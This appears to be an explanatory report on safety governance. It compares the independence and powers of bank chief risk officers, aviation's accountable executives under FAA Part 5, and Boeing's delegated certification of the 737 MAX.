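After the 2008 financial crisis, bank chief risk officers gained direct access to the board, a clearer claim to independence and, in the European Union, some protection from dismissal. A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees a bank's risk-taking without running the businesses that take the risks. These officers generally didn't gain a veto, whereas the Qualified Person has a veto but little protection from dismissal. Two studies found that US banks with stronger risk officers fared better in the crisis, but neither establishes that the risk officers were the reason.

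### Risk officers before the crisis

A bank makes money by taking risks, so its risk officer can't object to every loan that might go bad. The officer's job is to make sure the bank would survive if many loans went bad together, which is hard to judge from inside one department. One department may hold mortgages, another bonds backed by mortgages, and a third may lend to funds that own such bonds. Each can look safe by itself, yet a fall in house prices would hurt all three. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, quote Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, on firms whose senior managers hadn't realised how many ways they were exposed to risky mortgages.

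Traders may also see a risk and take it anyway. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a rare market crash for $10 million a year. Each year the bank has a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay out $400 million, so the expected cost is $20 million a year, twice the income. But the trader has a 77% chance of collecting five annual bonuses before any payout. Economists call the danger of such rare, very large losses "tail risk".

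HBOS, a large British mortgage lender that needed rescuing in 2008, shows how weak a risk manager's position could be. Paul Moore, who had run its regulatory risk department, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast. He said the chief executive then dismissed him and replaced him with someone who had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS denied dismissing him for raising concerns and cited an investigation by the accountants KPMG that had rejected his claims. Outsiders find such disputes hard to settle because a bank can usually give another reason for dismissing someone who objects.

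Chief risk officers had become common by 2008, but few were senior. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Only 40% of them had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. Over the whole period, however, the risk officer was an executive officer in only about 40% of cases and one of the five best-paid executives in about 20%, counting each company once per year.

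Their boards weren't much better prepared. In 69% of cases, no independent director on the committee that oversaw risk had ever worked in finance. A risk officer who brought a complicated concern to that committee might first have had to explain the product involved.

The spread of the job title is therefore weak evidence of how much power came with it. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks were appointing risk managers merely to satisfy their supervisors and leaving power with the trading desks.

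### Direct access to the board

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, tried to strengthen the role of chief risk officer. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010, and the committee has since republished the principles in a consolidated set of guidelines.

According to the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet them without executive directors. The officer must have access to all necessary information, and shouldn't manage or have financial responsibility for a business that earns revenue. This last restriction is close to what America's nuclear rules mean by independence from cost and schedule.

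The principles also discourage "dual hatting", in which one person holds two conflicting jobs. The chief operating officer, for example, shouldn't also be the chief risk officer, except perhaps at a small bank that can't afford both. NASA combined two jobs in a similar way in May 2026, when it gave the post of chief engineer to its chief operating officer.

But the Basel Committee can't make a bank do any of this. Its principles are guidance that each country's authorities apply as they see fit, and their effect depends on national law.

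The US Federal Reserve turned some of these ideas into binding rules in 2014. Its *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets. Each must have a board committee that deals only with risk and meets at least once a quarter. The committee's chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, which addresses the lack of expertise that Ellul and Yerramilli found.

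The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Reporting to both makes sense because a risk officer who reports only to the chief executive depends on that person to pass bad news to the board. One who reports only to a committee may see its members four times a year, and may hear about a deal after the bank has signed it.

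Under dual reporting, the chief executive is still one of the risk officer's bosses. The Federal Reserve rules partly address this by requiring the risk officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus that rose with trading profits would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the rules don't specify who may dismiss the risk officer, so the chief executive may still be able to replace them.

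### Protection from dismissal

In the EU, Article 76 of Directive 2013/36/EU forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without the prior approval of "the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. In some countries, these directors sit on a separate supervisory board. A chief executive who wants to dismiss the head of risk for raising objections must therefore persuade them first. The head of risk must also have direct access to these directors, so they can hear both sides.

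An amendment, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), extended this protection to the heads of internal audit and compliance, the work of making sure that a bank obeys its regulators. Like the head of risk, they must be independent of the bank's executives and able to warn the supervisory directors about a danger. The original rule might not have covered someone like Moore, whose job at HBOS was close to compliance, but the new one probably would.

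Member states had until 10 January 2026 to put the amendment into national law, but many were late. *CRD VI consequences for M&A transactions*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, reported that most had not yet published their final legislation.

This protection is limited because the supervisory directors may side with the chief executive. They chose the chief executive, and they have little reason to doubt that choice while the bank is growing fast and making record profits. The directive doesn't require the regulator to agree to the risk officer's dismissal. A chief executive could also leave the risk officer in place but deny the department the staff it needs.

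The Basel principles cover some of these gaps. The board or its risk committee should review the risk officer's pay and budget and approve any dismissal. If the bank removes the risk officer, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An announcement might alarm investors, which gives the board a reason to settle a disagreement another way. A bank might still avoid much of the embarrassment by persuading the risk officer to resign.

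Britain added personal accountability. Since 2016, a large bank has needed a regulator's approval before its chief risk officer takes up the post, and it must give the regulator a statement of the officer's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban a risk officer who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The 2024 EU amendment similarly requires banks to keep a written statement of each senior manager's duties. National authorities must also be able to fine individuals up to €5 million for certain breaches, or temporarily ban them from working at a bank.

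As with the Qualified Person, the threat of a penalty can strengthen an honest risk officer's position in an argument, but it can also encourage defensive paperwork. A risk officer who sends the board 40 warnings a month can nearly always show that one of them mentioned the problem, but the directors may have stopped reading them.

### Why most risk officers don't have a veto

Suppose a bank's board has set a $500 million limit on how much the bank could lose on any one client. One trading desk's client has been increasing its bets, and the bank could now lose $800 million if that client fails. The client pays good fees, and the head of the desk wants to leave the position alone.

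Under the American rules, the chief risk officer oversees the setting of such limits and checks that the bank keeps to them. The officer must report weaknesses in risk management to the risk committee and see that someone fixes them promptly. The rules don't expressly give the officer power to order the desk to cut the position.

The EU directive uses somewhat stronger language. The risk management department must take an active part in all material decisions about risk, and must have "control over the effective implementation of the risk strategy". A determined risk officer could argue that this includes making the desk obey the limit. But the directive leaves the board's responsibilities unchanged and doesn't expressly let the risk officer forbid a trade.

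The Basel Committee says the risk department may in some cases direct the trading desk to reduce the risk or offset it with another trade. If the bank instead decides to accept a position above its limit, the Committee says the risk department should report the exception to the board and keep monitoring it. This reporting duty resembles the British nuclear rule on rejected advice, although the report goes to the bank's own directors rather than to a regulator.

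| | Basel principles | US rule for large holding companies | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the risk officer can address directly | Board or its risk committee | Risk committee and chief executive | Supervisory directors |
| Who must approve a dismissal | Board or its risk committee | Not specified | Supervisory directors |
| Power to block a transaction | Some banks grant one | Not specified | Control over the risk strategy, but no express veto |
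| Legal force | Guidance | Binding | Binding through national law |

A bank can still give its chief risk officer a veto through its own rules. The Basel principles discuss risk officers who sit on the credit committee, which approves large loans. These officers learn about loans early, but they may be reluctant to criticise a loan later if they voted for it. Some banks have therefore found it better to let the risk officer veto loans but not approve them. For a similar reason, Britain's nuclear regulator does not let safety committees endorse proposals.

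Limits are more practical than a wider veto, because a large bank makes far too many trades for one executive to review, and most are harmless. The board agrees in advance to refuse trades that would take a desk over its limit. A desk that wants to exceed its limit has to ask for an exception, and the risk officer can concentrate on those requests.

Risk limits only work if the head of a trading desk cannot exceed them first and explain later. In practice, a risk officer's power depends heavily on who may grant an exception, how long it lasts and what happens to the position in the meantime.

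The Basel principles come closest to a stop rule where they say a bank should delay a new product or major transaction until it has adequate ways to manage the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as the Columbia board wanted NASA to do. But the principles are guidance, and they call only for the risk department to give its views during the approval process.

### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

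Ellul and Yerramilli combined six measures into an index of the strength of a bank's risk management.

- Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's.
- Two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

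They weighted the six measures using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so they didn't have to decide for themselves which mattered most. The average index value rose from 0.479 in 1994 to 0.729 in 2009.

The study measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days each year, roughly 13 days. Across the whole sample, the average fall was 4.7%.

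Banks with a stronger index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Across banks, an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely a figure varies) in the index went with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a reduction of 13.2%. If a bank's shares would otherwise have fallen 4.7% on a typical bad day, these reductions would make the fall about 4.4% or 4.1%. The difference is real but modest, and it doesn't suggest that a well-paid risk officer makes a bank safe.

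Results look stronger for the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, when banks that had stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits. A one-standard-deviation increase in the risk management index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk and a return on assets that was higher by 89% of the average. The second figure is probably so large because average profits were so low in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects, which come from comparisons that can't account for every difference between banks.

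One of their results weakens the most natural explanation, that strong risk officers protected their banks by keeping them out of risky mortgages. Those banks at first seemed to hold fewer mortgage-backed securities without a government guarantee, as that explanation predicts, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed more fully for bank size.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked at reporting lines instead, in a sample of up to 372 US banks. It measured each bank's performance in 2007 and 2008 by share returns and return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though for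 most banks doing better meant losing less.

The same study found that more familiar features of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no significant difference or were associated with worse results. One possible reason is that independent directors can't act on a danger unless someone tells them about it, which a risk officer who reports to them directly can do.

Neither study proves that stronger risk officers caused the better results, because banks choose how to treat their risk officers. For example, a cautious chief executive might turn down risky mortgages and also promote the risk officer. The bank would do well in a crash and score highly on the index, but it might have done just as well without the promotion.

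Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that banks do have lasting characters of this kind. The banks whose shares lost the most during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade. They also didn't strengthen it any faster, so the losses apparently didn't persuade them to listen more to their risk officers.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of its fixed traits. The comparison can't rule out that a new chief executive cut risky lending and promoted the risk officer at about the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole pattern, but accepted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

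The study by Aebi and colleagues has the same problem and covers only one crisis. It also compares reporting to the board with reporting to someone else, while the American rule requires both at once. The study therefore supports reporting to the board but doesn't test the combination.

Both studies are better evidence about risk officers' standing and access to the board than about their power to block business. Neither study measured whether a risk officer could veto a trade or how hard it was to dismiss the officer. Banks need little evidence to justify giving risk officers direct access to the board, because a few meetings a year cost a large bank almost nothing. A veto over profitable business would cost more, and these studies don't show whether it would be worth it.

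### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune, used borrowed money to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. When some of those shares fell sharply in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that had financed many of the bets, lost about $5.5 billion.

The bank had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and limits on its exposure to each client. One client, Archegos, had been over its limits for months. The staff who dealt with Archegos and members of the risk department knew this. They had discussed asking for more collateral, the cash or securities that a client hands over in case it can't pay, but they hadn't obtained enough when Archegos collapsed.

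Better access to the board or a veto would have helped only if someone had used it, and a person who doesn't think a problem is urgent enough to report probably won't veto it either. At Credit Suisse, as on the Deepwater Horizon, the people closest to the danger underestimated it, but Credit Suisse already had a clear warning from its own limits.

A limit that automatically blocked a client from making new trades once it was exceeded, until the client provided more collateral, would have been more useful. The bank wouldn't have needed anyone to speak up, and the people who wanted to keep the client happy would have had to get somebody senior to sign an exception. A hold point at a nuclear plant works the same way. The bank would have lost some fees from impatient clients.

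### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had more than $200 billion of assets, so American rules required it to have a chief risk officer. The post was vacant for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. The rule requires a company to appoint a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves, and the bank can keep operating in the meantime. A medicine company without a Qualified Person must suspend releases, but a bank probably couldn't suspend business in the same way, because customers need their money every day. A regulator could instead forbid the bank to take on new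 kinds of risk while the post is empty.

The vacancy is only part of the explanation, because the bank had bought most of the bonds earlier, when it did have a chief risk officer. Michael Barr, then the US central bank's vice chair for supervision, reported in April 2023 that the bank's own measurements had shown too much interest-rate risk, and that its managers had responded by changing the assumptions behind the measurements. Managers who can change how risk is measured can meet a limit without reducing the risk, so a risk officer needs control over how the bank measures risk as well as how much it takes.

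The FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, observed that banks with poor governance and risk management were more likely to fail in both 2008 and 2023. This is plausible, but poor governance is easier to recognise after a bank has failed. In 2023 the agency proposed new governance standards for the larger banks it supervises, but withdrew them in March 2025.

The requirement to have a chief risk officer has lasted longer. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still required holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion of assets to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The rule for these smaller companies also does not expressly give the officer a veto, and it does not specify who may dismiss the officer.

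## Why does aviation make one executive answerable for safety?

Aviation makes one executive answerable for safety because fixing hazards costs money, and only someone at the top of the company can be sure of finding it. Most of the arrangements described so far give safety staff some independence from line management, but this one gives final responsibility to the person who already controls the budget, the staff and the flights. That makes hazards easier to fix once the executive knows about them, but the same person usually answers for profit too. The law also requires a system for finding hazards and reporting them to the executive. The evidence that such systems prevent accidents is encouraging but limited.

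### The accountable manager and the accountable executive

European law calls this person the accountable manager. The rule is ORO.GEN.210 of EU Regulation 965/2012 on air operations, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The British version, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, requires every operator to name an accountable manager with enough authority to make sure that its work is properly funded and follows the rules. This manager must also set up and maintain an effective management system. The operator nominates one or more other people, ultimately responsible to the accountable manager, to make sure it keeps complying with the rules.

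The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements* lets an aircraft manufacturer's chief executive nominate someone else as accountable manager, if that person's position carries enough authority. The accountable manager must make sure all the necessary resources are available, so a safety director who has to ask the finance department for money probably wouldn't qualify.

The American equivalent is the accountable executive, under Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), from the government's online edition of the code, requires this executive to be the final authority over the company's operations, control the money and staff they require, and retain "ultimate responsibility" for the operations' safety performance. Other managers can run the safety system on the executive's behalf, but the word "retain" implies that the executive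 is still responsible.

Part 5 doesn't require the regulator to approve the executive's appointment, whereas British rules require approval for chief risk officers at large banks. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions to its inspectors (FAA, 2026), the company designates the executive and the agency judges the safety system by its performance. Part 5 itself sets no fine or ban for an executive who neglects the job. Its main effect is that the FAA knows whom to hold responsible, and that this person can't blame a budget somebody else set.

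### The system around the executive

No executive can inspect every aircraft, so Part 5 also requires a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The system has four components.

- Safety policy sets the company's objectives and commits it to providing the necessary resources. The accountable executive must sign it.
- Safety risk management identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and develops ways to reduce it.
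- Safety assurance checks whether those measures work, through audits, investigations and a confidential system in which employees can report hazards "without concern of reprisal".
- Safety promotion covers training and communication, including telling employees why the company has changed a procedure.

The executive must appoint enough managers to run the system, and they must regularly report to the executive on its performance. A safety manager can therefore report to the top of the company without going through the head of flight operations. But Part 5 doesn't give the safety manager the power to ground an aircraft or any protection from dismissal.

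The rules on checking compliance are also fairly weak. The company must audit its operations and investigate reports that someone may have broken a rule. Appendix B requires auditors at nuclear plants to be independent of the department they audit, but Part 5 doesn't expressly require this. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, an international review recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to keep their system safety staff independent of the design organisation. Part 5 doesn't expressly require this independence either.

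### From a pilot's report to a funded correction

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, the 2024 rule that extended Part 5 to more companies, gives the example of an airline whose pilots notice that landings at one airport have become harder. The pilots tell their managers, who see that several reports describe the same problem and assess it. The example ends when the managers notify the airport, before anyone has to spend money.

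Suppose the company is a charter operator that lands there 400 times a year, and the cause is a new hangar that makes the wind swirl near the runway. The airport can't move the hangar. The safety manager estimates that each landing has a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident costing $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Simulator training would halve the risk and cost $200,000 a year.

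The training is clearly worth buying because it avoids an expected loss of $500,000. But the head of flight operations would have to pay for it from a fixed budget, to prevent an accident expected about once in 50 years, while a memo reminding pilots to take care would be free. The accountable executive can increase the budget to cover the training, and can also cancel flights to that airport on windy days until the pilots have finished it.

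Before introducing the training, the company has to evaluate whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. Afterwards it must monitor the results, perhaps by comparing landing data from before and after the course. If the training doesn't help, the company has to analyse the risk again. It must keep a record of the assessment for as long as the training remains relevant, and the FAA can ask to see it.

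This process can fail even if everyone follows the rule. The company itself defines acceptable risk and decides which levels of management may accept it. If the head of flight operations is allowed to accept a 1 in 20,000 risk, the executive might never hear about the hangar. Or the executive might hear about it and decide not to pay. Part 5 contains no equivalent of a nuclear hold point, so the flights would continue.

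If the executive rejected the training and an accident followed, a written assessment recommending it would look very bad. This gives the executive a reason to approve the training, but it also gives the safety manager's colleagues a reason to ask for milder wording in the assessment.

### Do safety management systems prevent accidents?

Safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but few high-quality studies have evaluated them. Thomas (2012) reached this conclusion in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents. The studies he found didn't make clear whether some parts of a system matter more than others.

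Thomas also found that management commitment affects attitudes to safety. That is some reason to involve a senior executive, but better attitudes don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and an executive can be legally accountable without being committed. We can therefore learn little from his review about whether naming one responsible person helps.

The ATSB's *Safety Management Systems* noted that aviation, shipping and railways had all recently written such systems into their regulations, although there was little empirical evidence of how they influence safety. Darby (2013), in the Flight Safety Foundation article *SMS Under the Microscope*, asked whether the concept had been "oversold". A later International Transport Forum report, also titled *Safety Management Systems*, observed that many experts believe the systems have improved safety management, but that the benefit is hard to demonstrate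 because relevant statistics are lacking.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Every US airline had a system acceptable to the FAA by 2018, so researchers can no longer compare US airlines with and without one. Charter companies adopted these systems at different times, but those that volunteered early may already have been more careful. The studies of bank risk officers had the same problem.

When the FAA extended the requirement in 2024, it cited "anecdotal evidence" from volunteer companies. One reported that its executives now learned of new safety issues sooner, and that formal action followed within hours for high-risk issues and within 90 days for low-risk ones. An accountable executive is supposed to produce these results, but this is only one company's account of its own performance.

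The FAA also looked at past accidents. From 2015 to 2019, charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents, which killed 121 people, and air tour operators had 33, which killed 16. The agency identified 39 accidents with deaths or serious injuries that a safety management system could have mitigated. Analysts judged this in hindsight, when the hazards were much easier to recognise, so the figure doesn't show how many of these accidents involved hazards that a working system would have caught in time.

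The FAA estimated that the new rule would cost $47.4 million a year but did not put a dollar value on its benefits. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round number chosen for illustration, the rule would have to prevent about five deaths a year to justify its cost. Charter, commuter and air tour accidents killed about 27 people a year, so that is roughly one in six of those deaths. This calculation understates the benefits because it ignores injuries, damaged aircraft and any deaths that better manufacturing prevents elsewhere. It also understates the cost, because the FAA's figure leaves out what companies spend on correcting the hazards they find, and an accountable executive matters most for that spending.

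### Charter operators and manufacturers

Part 5 originally covered only airlines. The 2024 rule added charter, commuter and commercial air tour operators, and companies such as Boeing that hold both the design approval and the production certificate for the same aircraft, engine or propeller. It also covers some manufacturers that build under licence or license their designs to others. The FAA gave existing charter and air tour operators three years to comply, until 28 May 2027, after initially proposing two.

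Existing manufacturers face the same deadline but closer supervision. They had to submit a plan for the FAA's approval by November 2024, and those that hold both certificates must send the agency a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months. Existing charter operators only have to declare that they have a system that meets the rule. The FAA's instructions to its inspectors allow either the accountable executive or another senior manager to sign the declaration. That seems odd, since the accountable executive's role exists to make one person answerable.

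Progress toward compliance was uneven in 2026. In a survey of 77 respondents by Vertical Aviation International, a trade association, just under half said they already complied, while about a quarter had only just begun or hadn't started (Hill, 2026, *VAI survey*). In April, the commuter airline Southern Airways Express claimed to be one of only nine commuter operators to have confirmed a working system (Gollan, 2026, *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system*). Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported in August that most operators had not yet said they would meet the requirement, though some may have had a system but not yet filed the declaration.

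Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026) estimates that a company new to safety management systems needs six to 12 months to set one up. A company that starts in October 2026 could therefore easily miss the deadline.

About 54% of charter and commuter operators have two aircraft or fewer, according to a member of a trade association's safety committee quoted in Business Aviation Insider. The owner of such a company probably controls all the money already and hears about most problems directly, so the title of accountable executive changes little. The role should matter more at a large airline, where several layers of management separate the executive from the pilots. Part 5 partly accounts for this difference by exempting companies where one pilot does all the work from 13 of its provisions, including the requirement for a confidential reporting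 system.

Small operators often rely on outside consultants, according to AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate*. A consultant can supply expertise that a company with two aircraft doesn't have. But an owner could also buy a manual and sign the policy without changing how the company operates. The FAA intends to check how each operator's safety management system performs, which should catch some of these cases.

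### Answering for safety and for profit

The main objection to this model is that the person who answers for safety also answers for profit. The accountable executive has the same conflict of interest as the plant manager with the doubtful valve, but has authority over the whole company. Part 5 doesn't forbid tying the executive's bonus to profits, and the executive can accept a risk without anyone else in the company agreeing.

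In the hangar example, the executive had a financial reason to pay for the training, because the company would have borne the whole $50 million cost of an accident. Suppose instead that the company would bear only $10 million, with the rest falling on passengers, their families and insurers. The training would then save the company an expected $100,000 a year and still cost $200,000. An executive who cared only about profit would refuse it, even though it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Making one executive answerable can resolve a conflict between two departments, but it does much less to resolve one between the company and everyone else. Regulators and courts can reduce that conflict by making the company or the executive pay for more of the harm.

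One argument is that only this executive can fund safety. A safety manager with a veto could have stopped flights to the airport but couldn't have bought the simulator training. Someone has to weigh safety against other uses of the company's money, and it may be better for the law to name that person than to leave the decision to a budget meeting where no one is answerable for it.

The other is that the executive would find it hard to deny knowing that the safety system was failing, because they must review the company's safety performance and receive regular reports. They could still be unaware of particular hazards, because managers further down choose what goes into the reports, and the company may let those managers accept some risks themselves. An executive who prefers not to know about awkward hazards could approve generous limits on the risks managers may accept.

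A company could close much of this gap by sending every serious risk to the executive and requiring a written decision either to accept it or to pay to correct it. It could also let the safety manager suspend the affected flights until the executive decides. Part 5 allows both measures but doesn't require them.

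## What went wrong with delegated safety approval at Boeing?

Boeing employees did most of the official approval work for the company's 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of them knew of problems with the plane's flight-control software and didn't tell the agency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing chose, managed and paid these employees, which put them in a poor position to act for a regulator. But this explains only part of the failure. Boeing had also designed the software badly, no rule specifically required the employees to report some of what they knew, and FAA offices didn't share information with one another. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, but according to the FAA, pressure on these employees continued.

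### Why the FAA relies on company employees

Before a US manufacturer can sell a new airliner for domestic use, the FAA must certify the design. Under delegated approval, the FAA assigns part of this work to employees of the company seeking the certificate. The agency has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The company must show that its aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA remains responsible for finding that it does.

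If Boeing designs a new bracket for a cabin shelf, a Boeing engineer who has worked on brackets for 20 years can check the test results against the rules in an afternoon. An FAA engineer might need a week to learn enough to do this, and would then have less time to review an unfamiliar design whose failure could bring down the aircraft. The FAA intended to delegate the low-risk, well-understood items and review the new or safety-critical ones itself.

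The agency also has few people. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. That is more than 60 per engineer, and the engineers also did their own certification work. An international review of the MAX's certification found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of them were new to the work. The staff shortage was a good reason to delegate, but it also made the delegated work hard to check.

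Unions representing FAA staff warned about this in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and argued that trusting a profit-making company to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they identified a real weakness.

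### From FAA appointees to a company unit

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which it phased in fully over the next four years. Under this system the FAA authorises a company, which runs a unit of employees who act for the agency.

| | Individual representatives | Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
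| Who supervised their FAA work | A contact at the FAA | Managers and advisers at Boeing |
| Who paid them | Their employer, or their clients if they were consultants | Boeing |

Boeing had paid many of these engineers under the old system too, so the new conflict of interest came mainly from the other two changes. Boeing now chose the engineers who judged its designs and managed them during that work.

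The new system also reduced the number of questions that reached FAA experts, which was one of its aims. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between unit members and the agency. The international review found that these layers prevented members from freely raising concerns with the FAA.

One former Boeing engineer, who had worked under both systems, told the Seattle Times that representatives under the old system "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check was gone, but it may have been weaker than he remembered, because the FAA seldom removed anyone. In one case, the FAA became concerned about a representative's work in 1997 but didn't end his appointment until January 2001.

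Boeing's unit took on much more of the MAX's certification work as the project went on. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, the unit had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, but later delegated those as well.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew about MCAS

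The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in certain extreme situations. MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could make it push the nose down during normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

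Unit members had asked about both dangers before the MAX entered service. One asked what MCAS would do with a false sensor reading, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. In 2016 another member asked about repeated activation, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim during a flight. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed either concern to the FAA.

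In a simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Several unit members knew of this result between 2015 and 2018. They didn't tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

An earlier decision affected how the FAA saw the software. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a unit member approved a plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyer told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the staff had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record showed the staff meant to use that name only inside Boeing.

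In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. It didn't update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. Staff in that office learned of the change only after the first crash. FAA test pilots in another office already knew, because the change affected their flight tests, but they didn't tell their colleagues. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful when they let Boeing remove it from the flight manual.

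In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash.

### Engineering, information and independence

MCAS was dangerous because of engineering mistakes. Boeing's designers let one sensor control a powerful system, and they kept their assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault even after their own test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. An independent reviewer who shared their assumptions would also have missed the danger, as happened at Davis-Besse.

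Unlike on the Deepwater Horizon, some of the people with official responsibilities at Boeing did ask the right questions, but they had no easy way to put them to anyone outside the company. According to the international review, FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have realised that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. This is plausible, but the reviewers already knew from two crashes what to look for, and the FAA test pilots who knew of the redesign didn't alert the other offices.

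The clearest failure of independence was the 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS. The stated worry was that the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training, which would have cost Boeing and its customers money. A person acting for the FAA should have wanted the agency to know that MCAS was new.

The other cases are harder to classify. A unit member who accepts that a problem violates no requirement may honestly agree, or may want to avoid an argument with colleagues. Someone who fears for their career may also find it easy to believe that a report is unnecessary. In the files, a failure of independence can therefore look like a failure of communication.

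A duty to report could have helped even if no unit member felt brave enough to speak out, while protection from dismissal would have helped only those who already wanted to. A rule like Britain's on rejected nuclear safety advice could have required Boeing to tell the FAA whenever a unit member raised a concern about a system whose failure might be catastrophic, and to explain why it had closed the matter. Limiting the rule to such systems would have spared the FAA's small staff from reading reports on every minor part.

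### The 2016 survey and other evidence of pressure

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 members who took part, 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. The members named a heavy workload, the schedule and their dual role as causes.

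The survey recorded whether members perceived undue pressure, not whether they gave in to it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describes the 39% in one place as having "experienced" undue pressure and in another as having perceived "potential" undue pressure. Members with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. If the unit had about 1,500 members in 2016, as it did a few years later, and those who didn't respond had felt no pressure, the true share would be about 14%. But some may not have responded because they were afraid, and even 14% is a lot among employees who are supposed to act for a regulator.

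Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, the same fear that keeps some workers from using stop-work authority.

The dual role was a basic flaw in the unit's design. The 2021 audit, as quoted by World of Aviation, confirmed that some engineers had worked on a design for Boeing and then approved it for the FAA. Boeing could have kept delegation and still adopted the nuclear industry's rule that designers may not verify their own work.

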